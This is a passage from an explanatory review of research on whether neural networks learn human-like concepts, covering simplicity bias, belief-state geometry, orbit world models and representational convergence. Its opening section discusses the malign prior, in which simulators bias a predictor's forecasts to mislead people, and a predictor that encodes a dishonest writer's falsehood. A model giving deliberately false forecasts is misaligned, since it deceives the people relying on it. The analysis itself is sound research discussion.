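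Bridge rules also distort which ideas count as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over a camera. A standard learner needs very few bits to add "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black", because "every pixel is black" is a simple statement about its data. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, and a physicist would dismiss the idea at once. Two learners with the same preference for short descriptions can therefore differ on which concepts are natural if one describes its observations and the other describes the world.

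In Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the universe from no particular viewpoint. The learner searches that universe for places where its own source code is running, and it should expect to observe the inputs to that code. This removes the need for bridge rules, and so removes the simulators' main advantage in simplicity. Kosoy conjectures but has not proved that different learners of this kind in the same universe would come to agree.

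The approach may not be enough if the simulators really run copies of the learner. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes aliens who build whole Earth-like planets and run the same predictors there. A learner searching for its own code would find it on those planets too. The essay discusses giving more weight to copies whose decisions have more influence, but that requires knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter.

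### Whose concepts would the predictor use?

If the malign prior argument held, the shortest hypothesis might still contain human concepts. Simulators with limited computing power would need ways to predict our world that take less computation than simulating its physics, and might use concepts such as trees and people much as we do. But because they would use these concepts for their own ends, the predictor's forecasts about trees could be false whenever the simulators had something to gain from misleading us, even if a test found that it relies on a recognisable concept of a tree.

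A text predictor can face a milder version of this problem even when no other universe is involved. To predict a dishonest writer well, it may need to represent both what the writer believes and what the writer wants readers to believe. It could have an accurate concept of a safe bridge, represent a particular bridge as unsafe, and still correctly predict that the writer's next word after "the bridge is" will be "safe".

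## What do trained neural networks learn when the right answer is known?

Nobody has a list of the right variables for a letter or a novel, so nobody can check whether a language model has learned them. Researchers avoid this problem by generating data from rules they chose, training a network on the data, and looking inside the network for the structure those rules imply. The results tell us about simplicity-seeking learners only if neural networks are simplicity-seeking, and there is now good evidence that some are.

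### Do networks favour simple functions?

A network with more parameters than training examples can fit those examples in very many ways. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies this using rules that turn seven bits into a yes or no. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 such rules. After a network has learned the answers for half the inputs, 2^64 rules still fit. Picking one of these at random would do no better than chance on the other half, but ordinary networks do much better when the true rule is simple.

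Much of the explanation applies before training starts. As noted earlier, the probability that a network with random parameters computes a given rule falls roughly as 2^−K, where K is the rule's complexity as measured by compression. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These trends cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity. With a weaker bias toward simple rules, complex rules would be far more likely overall because there are so many more of them. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), for example, 100-bit rules would together be 2^25, or about 33 million, times as probable as 50-bit rules.

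Earlier work had found this preference but had not shown that it caused networks to generalise. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference in networks built from a particular S-shaped function by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, which makes the networks' behaviour chaotic and their rules more complex. In the most chaotic networks, the simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but complex rules were so numerous that together they were more probable. After training, these networks fitted the same 64 answers perfectly but made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly.

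This is strong evidence about small networks and yes-or-no rules. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern of errors for handwritten digits and small photographs, but they had to use a cruder measure of complexity and couldn't calculate the probabilities needed for a full test. They suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from further biases that training adds. A language model probably has some preference for simple functions too, but nobody has measured it this way.

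A preference for simple functions doesn't always lead to human concepts either. If every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, "the background is green" is a simpler rule than anything about cows, and it fits the training data just as well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems usually depend on such superficial features and miss the subtler regularities that define a concept. It proposes using a deliberately small network to detect these shortcuts, on the grounds that anything such a small network can solve is suspiciously easy.

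### A fractal inside a transformer

Researchers can calculate the belief state that an ideal observer of an artificial source with known hidden states should have after any sequence, meaning the probability it should assign to each hidden state, and then look for that belief state in a network. Shai and colleagues did this with a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. For Mess3, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The belief states that follow from all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with intricate detail at every scale.

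Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, then examined its residual stream. At each position in the text, this is a list of 64 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that best matched the correct beliefs. When plotted, these sums formed the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 numbers to combine might produce almost any picture, so Shai and colleagues needed controls. The fractal was blurred early in training and sharpened gradually, which rules out the architecture and the random starting weights as its source. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also reproduced the fractal correctly for the other 80%. They then shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the shape of the target but broke its connection with the text. With the shuffled beliefs, the regression put every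 point near the centre of the triangle.

Mess3 can't show whether the network represents beliefs or only the odds of the next letter, because different beliefs always give different odds. A second source can distinguish these possibilities. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer who knows where the cycle starts has to remember the first bit to predict the third, even though the first bit doesn't change the odds of the second.

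This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network placed each pair of beliefs, then compared these distances with the distances between the true beliefs and with the differences in next-bit odds. The R², or share of variation explained, was 0.95 for the beliefs and only 0.31 for the odds. The network therefore stored distinctions that had no effect on its next prediction, even though it was trained only to predict the next bit.

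The last layer did not contain all of these distinctions, so anyone who examined only that layer would have undercounted them. The regression worked only when Shai and colleagues combined the activity of every layer. The last layer needs only the odds for the next bit, so it can merge beliefs that give the same odds, while earlier layers keep them separate.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the result to pretrained language models. When the prompt contained a long sequence from a hidden source, a linear probe could read the belief state from the models' activity, and altering that activity changed their predictions. However, the next-symbol probabilities are a weighted sum of the beliefs, so this effect may have come entirely from changing the part of the activity that encodes those probabilities. The paper also used unusually predictable sources,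 chosen for their distinctive belief patterns.

Ordinary text has no known belief states to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged in triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. Features can also fill such a shape by accident. Each feature then covers a small patch, and a point's position carries no information beyond which feature is active. Levinson regards the candidates as preliminary evidence of belief geometry.

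### Five hidden processes in one stream

A network could represent its beliefs correctly without dividing the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers make this division when nothing in the data marks it. They ran five hidden processes side by side, three that emit one of three symbols and two that emit one of four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. They encoded each combination as a single token with an arbitrary number and added a start-of-sequence token, for 433 in total. A token's number gives the network no hint that the token combines five symbols.

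As with the agents that passed messages around a ring, separate beliefs take far fewer numbers (5 × 2 = 10) than a joint one (3^5 − 1 = 242). Tracking the five processes separately loses no information as long as the observer's beliefs about them remain independent after each token. Shai and colleagues tested two situations where this condition holds and one where it fails.

| Relation between the processes | Do separate beliefs lose information? | What the networks learned |
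|---|---|---|
| They run independently | No | Separate beliefs, in about 11 dimensions |
| They form a chain, and each depends on the symbols of those before it | No | Separate beliefs again |
| They run independently, but random tokens replace some of the true ones | Yes | Roughly 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then a slow expansion if the noise was high |

Eleven dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135 by the same measure. The main networks couldn't have held the full joint belief, because their residual stream had only 120 dimensions. But networks with 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room, gave similar results.

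To test whether the network represented the five processes separately, Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and held the other four fixed. The representations overlapped heavily early in training, but by the end each occupied roughly its own plane, and the planes were nearly at right angles. The separation also appeared in the table that gives each token its starting vector, before any layer processes it. This table had about 12 significant dimensions, which matches the number needed for separate components, with two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol one.

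Noise breaks the independence because the five components of a token are either all genuine or all random. If the component from one process looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably random, so an ideal observer gives less weight to the other four as well. This makes beliefs about the five processes correlated, and a network that tracks them separately predicts slightly worse than it could. Networks still went through the ten-dimensional stage first at every noise level. When one token in five was random, they stayed close to it throughout training.

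Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for dividing the world into parts, even when this reduces accuracy. But a learner without this preference would also pass through a ten-dimensional stage if it picked up the most useful features first, because separate beliefs account for most of what can be predicted about these sequences. The similar results from larger networks without noise are harder to explain this way. Recurrent networks, an older design that passes one memory from step to step, also came closer to separate beliefs than to a joint one, though the difference was less clear in larger networks.

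Networks that keep independent processes in separate planes don't blend one process with another. This helps somewhat with the problem of blended variables, such as the sum and difference of a gear's rotation speed and temperature. But within a plane, any pair of axes describes the belief equally well, and the experiments don't single out one pair. The processes were also designed to be separate, whereas a tree, the wind and the light on its leaves constantly affect one another, so the noisy case is more realistic.

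### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn that law.

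They simulated ten million solar systems, rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues didn't then try to decode forces from its activity. They reasoned that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from a few examples of something new, and designed a test they call an inductive bias probe:

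1. Choose the state that the network ought to have learned. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. Vafa and colleagues made 100, each with a different linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
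4. Give the copies new inputs. For each pair of inputs, measure how well the output for one predicts the output for the other across all the copies.
5. Repeat this with a learner that receives the true state directly, and compare.

A network that extrapolates from the Newtonian state should give related outputs for two orbits in similar states, whichever dataset it was fine-tuned on. The orbit network often gave different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. It also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

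Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted strengths. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A learner that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

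The model may have lacked some of the information needed to compute the force. Force depends on a planet's own mass, but a light planet follows nearly the same path whatever its mass. Even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, roughly a third of the width of one of the 7,000 bins used to round positions. A model given only rounded positions may therefore be unable to infer a light planet's mass, and may not need it to predict the planet's path. This can't be the whole explanation, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

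The test gave similar results for the board game Othello. A network that tracks the state of the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position, and should be able to distinguish games that lead to different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, the same as an untrained transformer. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different positions, while the untrained one scored 0.84. Training seems to have made it group together positions that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The networks' boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.

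### Giving the network less history

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to get Newton's law from a transformer by changing how it learns. They first suspected a problem with rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. A transformer begins with an unrelated random vector for each value, so it has to learn from data that value 3,000 lies next to value 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the accurate distances that an inverse-square law requires. In simpler tests with waves, when the number of values doubled, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of them.

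Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space, but adding random noise to the inputs during training largely fixed this. The networks then predicted orbits better than ones that used rounded coordinates, though they still didn't represent forces precisely.

What made the difference was how much of the past a network could see. Newton's laws need only two recent positions. If r(t) is the planet's position, a(t) its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

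r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

A network given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds and used linear probes to look for the quantities each method needs.

| Positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for the size and shape of the ellipse |
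|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with more history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than an acceleration calculated from two. So the experimenters obtained Newton's variables only by removing information that a good predictor would use. The ellipse is also a reasonable choice of variable, because its size, shape and orientation stay constant as the planet moves, while the force changes at every moment. Wentworth's argument about gases would lead us to expect a long-range predictor to keep such conserved quantities.

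The figure of 0.999 for force doesn't show that the network has a separate variable for force. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a fixed weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. Acceleration and force are equivalent in these simulations, so when the time step is short, a linear probe could find the components of the force in any network that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a network with Newton's variables would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but their probes don't test this.

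### Leaving the network alone

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) accept the original style of training but criticize the test, arguing that fine-tuning changes what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried several ways of recovering forces on 50 sets of orbits outside its training range.

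| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unaltered network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The probe worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network. In early layers, force was harder to read with a weighted sum. This fits with Liu and colleagues' finding that the starting vectors map positions poorly, because later layers can correct some of the errors.

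Internò and colleagues also looked at what fine-tuning had removed. The star's mass varied in the original training data but always equaled the Sun's in the fine-tuning data, so the network could reduce its error with rules that work only for stars of that mass. After fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to find in the neurons that had changed most, while mass was as easy to find as before. Symbolic regression on the probe of the original network gave a formula with a 1/r² term, but with an added leftover term in place of the product of masses in Newton's law.

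Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. In simulations of a supernova, linear probes recovered almost nothing about the energy from networks that had predicted the explosion badly, with correlations of about 0.2 or less between the estimated and true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the network had learned the energy from the new labels.

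A linear probe that succeeds on one kind of data may fail on another. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and is then tested on blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* shows that, under simple assumptions, its error is about Φ(−sα). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s measures how well separated the blue squares and circles are, and α measures how closely the square-to-circle direction for red shapes lines up with the one for blue shapes. With s = 2, the error is 2% when the directions match perfectly (α = 1) and 16% when α = 0.5. In trained networks, α often levels off well below 1, so it matters that Internò and colleagues tested their probe on unfamiliar orbits.

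### Finding a variable and relying on it

Much of the apparent conflict between the orbit results arises because the two tests measure different things. A linear probe tests whether a short function can decode an abstraction from the network's activity, which is the weakest sense of having that abstraction. By that standard the orbit network has force, at least approximately. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the right state when it learns something new, and here the network fails. Both results can be true of the same network. If training on a narrow set of solar systems is enough to make a network discard speed and distance, those variables were present but had little influence on what it learned next.

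The criticism of fine-tuning still matters, because a fair test of whether a network relies on certain variables shouldn't reward it for dropping them. Internò and colleagues show this problem most clearly for the force data from our solar system. It is less clear that the problem explains the failure on the 100 synthetic datasets, whose outputs depended on the full Newtonian state.

The belief-state experiments meet a standard between these two. The networks represent separate processes in separate planes, and this organisation suggests that they have distinct internal variables, not just decodable information. But nobody fine-tuned those networks on new tasks to see whether they would extrapolate from the five processes, and they might have done as badly as the orbit network. The beliefs about the three-bit source were missing from the last layer, where the output for a new task is usually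 attached.

The Othello experiments show that the strongest standard has two versions. In the earlier experiments, Othello-GPT relied on its encoded board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested didn't use the board as a basis for learning other tasks. These findings come from different networks, but they are compatible because a variable can guide a network's ordinary predictions without shaping what it learns next. Someone who wants to build on a network's concepts needs the variable to do both.

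Even a network that stores the right variables may have the wrong rules for updating them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call an internal model faithful if it keeps the full state of its environment and if running the model forward gives the same result as letting the environment advance and then encoding its new state. They tested three leading systems that learn internal models to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. None succeeded at its task by modelling the motion faithfully. One of them, TD-MPC2, scored well when learning from images even though its internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts that had learned directly from rewards and let it plan with the internal model alone, its scores on the pendulum and the cart collapsed. In a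 constructed example, they added noise to a perfect model's rules of motion. A probe could still decode the state perfectly, so it did not reveal the error.

Training can encourage a network to use the right quantities but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the rounded coordinates and long history of the original orbit experiment, but also trained the transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts of future positions improved, even though it made them without using the part that estimated angular momentum. Yet across the systems they studied, more accurate estimates of a physical quantity did not always come with more reliable long-range forecasts.

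## Do large models converge with one another and with people?

Researchers can show the same photographs to two separately trained networks and check whether both organise them alike, even when nobody knows the right variables. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks increasingly do. They hypothesise that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions would be two kinds of shadow, and a network that learned enough from either would form much the same model of the world.

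Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect large models to converge. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. A larger network can compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely than two small ones to reach the same best solution. A preference for simple functions would narrow the choice further. But learners with different senses may never match completely, they add, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

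### Two ways to measure agreement

A network turns each item into a list of numbers. To compare two networks, researchers make a table for each one showing how similar its lists are for every pair of items, then compare the tables. They can't compare the lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the first number in one needn't correspond to the first in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use captioned photographs, building one table from the photographs and the other from the captions.

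Global measures use the whole table. The most common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A(i,j) and B(i,j) be the similarity of items i and j in the two networks, after subtracting the averages of each row and column. Then

CKA = Σ A(i,j) B(i,j) / √(Σ A(i,j)² × Σ B(i,j)²),

with the sums taken over all pairs. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

The other approach counts shared nearest neighbours. For each item, it lists the k most similar items in each network and records what fraction appear in both lists, regardless of their exact distances.

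Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision and language models on captioned images from Wikipedia, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The agreement was modest, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 1,024 images, the language model OpenLLaMA and the vision model DINOv2 shared an average of 13.5% of each image's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

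Neither measure can show that two networks use the same variables. Replacing the spinning gear's rotation speed and temperature with the two blends of them, each divided by √2, rotates the axes without changing any distance or similarity. A network that stores the blends therefore gets a perfect score when compared with one that stores the originals. High scores would support the weaker claim that the networks draw the same distinctions between items.

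*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects on conceptual grounds that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but networks could still be growing more alike, and this can be measured.

### Does the global trend survive calibration?

Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with the number of values a network uses per item, relative to the number of items. Larger models tend to use more values per item. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, so a deep model has more chances to get a high score by chance.

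To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the highest score over all layers, and repeated this many times. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, because the chance score there depends only on k and the number of items. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence of global convergence. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

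*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) traced the lost trend to how Gröger and colleagues had calibrated the best match. The paper measured how closely CKA followed model size in four families of language models, on a scale from −1 (CKA always fell as size increased) to 1 (it always rose).

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
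| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The threshold τ depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.35 and 0.20. The larger model scores higher before calibration, but afterwards it scores 0.19 and the small model scores 0.22. Calibration can therefore reverse a trend if the threshold grows fast enough with model size. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families.

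This doesn't establish global convergence. Shi and colleagues had predicted that LLaMA-1 would also keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the best, but it fell to −0.88. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically convincing trend. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme values before comparing networks, and without this step the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. Because omitting one routine step can reverse the trend in shared neighbours too, that trend is less secure than the calibration results suggest. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

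### Shared neighbours at different distances

CKA differs from the neighbour measure in two ways: it covers the whole table, and it takes account of distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these differences. They used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The share of links that two networks have in common rose with model capability, even after calibration. They concluded that the networks converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

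The tree captures less global structure than it may seem to, since it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement was higher in larger models.

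The result about distances also depends on how exact a match one requires. You and colleagues gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after scaling, and τ now sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network still gets half the full weight. With τ = 0.01, a difference of 1% reduces the weight to 0.37, and with τ = 0.0001 it leaves practically nothing. Hardly any two measurements of the same thing would pass the strictest test, so the failure there is unsurprising. The weaker trend at intermediate settings is more informative.

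To explain why neighbours would match better than distances, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that networks assign the same attributes to an object but weight them differently. For example, two networks might both represent robins and sparrows as having wings and beaks, while one gives more weight to colour. A robin's neighbours would then be mostly birds in both networks, but at different distances.

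Bangachev and colleagues tested this by using sparse autoencoders to describe each item with a few features. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the models' original activity did. Using few features can also favor separate attributes over blends. If few objects are both winged and red, storing "winged" and "red" separately takes fewer active features per object than storing their sum and difference. But this preference comes from the autoencoder, so while the result suggests that the items have a shared structure of attributes, it is weaker evidence that the networks themselves keep the attributes apart.

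### Broad categories match better than details

With only 1,024 images, a photograph's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images, and the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets.

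Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to scale. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the closest 1%, while ten among 15 million are the closest 0.00007%, so the second comparison requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the size of the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1%, the score stayed stable. The two accounts are compatible because vision and language models agree about broad groups but largely disagree about the order within them.

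Longer descriptions don't remove the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects broad differences, vision and language models then agreed 83–92% as well as two good vision models do. The figure was 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances. Language models agreed closely with one another on the fine order, so it isn't noise. Each kind of model arranges the details consistently, but differently from the other kind.

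Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether stronger ones still align better with vision models. Recent language models did much better than those in the original study on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their alignment with the vision model DINOv2 had levelled off. When strength was measured by text prediction, as Huh and colleagues had done, the trend towards better alignment in stronger models partly continued. The vision models may also have limited how far alignment could rise, since Koepke and colleagues didn't improve both kinds of model together.

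Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the captions. One person describes a photograph as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a sunny afternoon by the sea". In November 2026, Kutlu, in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), separated the content that captions of the same scene share from the choices of each writer. Under his assumptions,

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability,

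where each reliability is at most 1 and measures how consistently a model represents different observations of one scene.

For single captions of photographs, text reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.80 across 16 language models. Excluding the BLOOM family, which scored lower throughout, observed CKA with a large version of DINOv2 ranged from 0.27 to 0.52. After correction for text reliability, it ranged only from 0.64 to 0.67. The correction also changed the rankings on video clips, where a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every seven-billion-parameter model before correction but fell behind the Pythia model of that size afterwards. The encoder had scored well largely because it was less sensitive to wording.

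Kutlu tested the method by using two captions per clip to predict the alignment for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions. The average error was at most 0.004. A similar test on photographs did not reach the precision set in advance, so the corrected figures for photographs are less certain. In those figures, the three large language models align with DINOv2 only about 0.06 less than its best match among vision models from other families does. This is compatible with the findings of Koepke and colleagues, because CKA captures little fine detail.

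The training method also matters, perhaps more than size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn to predict their representation of one observation from another. It proves a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs. As Kutlu summarises the theorem, two JEPAs trained on different kinds of data reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if each learns from pairs of independent observations of the same scene. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for alignment with vision, compared with 0.154 for the language model Qwen2.5-72B, which is 660 times larger. But the JEPA was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, which probably gave it an advantage.

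### Do people prefer short descriptions?

If networks agree on broad categories, people might share those categories because they too look for short descriptions. The psychologist Jacob Feldman reported evidence of this preference in 2000. Participants learned rules that sorted objects by yes-or-no features, which could be, for example, whether an object is large or small, black or white, and square or triangular. Rules were harder to learn when the shortest logical formula for them was longer.

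| Objects that belong | Mentions of a feature in the shortest formula |
|---|---|
| Black ones | 1 |
| Large black ones and small white ones | 4 |
| Large black ones and small square ones | 4 |
| Those with an odd number of the features large, black and square | 10 |

In experiments from 1961, people found the first rule easiest and the last one hardest, as the formula lengths predict. But they also found the second rule easier than the third, although both formulas have four mentions. One likely reason is that the second rule lets people ignore shape. If "matches" were a basic operation, the second rule would also need only two mentions, one for size and one for colour. Formula length explains part of what makes a concept hard for people, but which formulas are short depends on the operations their minds already have.

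People also favour simple explanations of what they see. In an online experiment, 202 people saw ten dots scattered around a hidden point and had to decide which of two shapes contained it. In one version, the shapes were a spot and a line. When the dots lay midway between them, the spot was the more likely answer, because a line could have produced dots in many other places. People did favour the spot, but they gave this kind of simplicity more than four times the ideal weight relative to the distance of the dots. In another version, the shapes differed in length, and people gave that difference only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Perhaps people overuse the forms of simplicity that are easy to see.

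A second group of 201 people only had to pick the shape closest to the centre of the dots. They favoured simpler shapes even though simplicity was irrelevant to the task. Neural networks trained on this second task showed almost no such preference, while networks trained on the first task learned a nearly ideal one. Mingard and colleagues measured a different bias, which concerns how simple a function the network computes. A network can compute a simple function without favouring simple explanations, so two learners that both count as simplicity-seeking may sort the same evidence differently.

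### Comparing models with people directly

In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared how language models and people categorize 1,049 items, using 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They grouped the items by their representations in each model. These groups matched the human categories well above chance, but the representations poorly reflected people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers also scored the models' groups and the human categories on a trade-off between compression and lost detail. The models' groups scored better, which the researchers interpret as a stronger tendency to compress.

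That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The score measured lost detail by how widely a group's members were spread in the model's own space. The grouping method searches for groups with little spread, so human categories were bound to do worse. People may also keep distinctions for purposes the score doesn't measure, such as knowing which birds can fly. The weak match on typicality is better evidence of a real difference because it doesn't depend on this score.

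In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision models with people, using tasks in which people pick the odd one out of three images. Human judgments form a hierarchy, from fine distinctions between similar objects to broad ones such as living or non-living, and the models didn't capture all of its levels. The researchers trained one model to imitate human choices, then used it to adjust several others. The adjusted models agreed better with people and performed better on unfamiliar images. Ordinary training had therefore missed some human structure that was also useful for other tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that better models will find all of that structure on their own, though larger models or different training might still do so.

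Agreement in representations doesn't guarantee agreement in behaviour. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, compared the mistakes people and networks make in memory tasks. Participants saw a series of images and judged whether two of them showed the same category of object, the same particular object, or an object in the same position. Twenty people did each of the 12 tasks. Some networks received the images through a pretrained vision model, while others received symbols for the object's category, identity, position, rotation and size.

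The networks with images made more human-like choices in all 18 conditions. Their correlation with people's responses was 0.199 higher on average, even though Bai and colleagues had matched the two kinds of network for accuracy. The best network's agreement with people was still only 64% as high as the agreement between groups of people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, was more accurate than people on all three kinds of judgment, but its pattern of errors on category questions was less human-like than that of the other general-purpose models tested.

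Bai and colleagues then froze the memory component of a network trained on symbols and retrained the parts around it to work with images. The resulting network's correlation with people was 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 of a network trained on images throughout. The reverse exchange helped very little. The difference therefore came mainly from the input. In the symbolic code, any two different objects are equally far apart, so the input doesn't make any particular pair easier to confuse. Images make some objects look alike, and people and networks tend to confuse the same ones.

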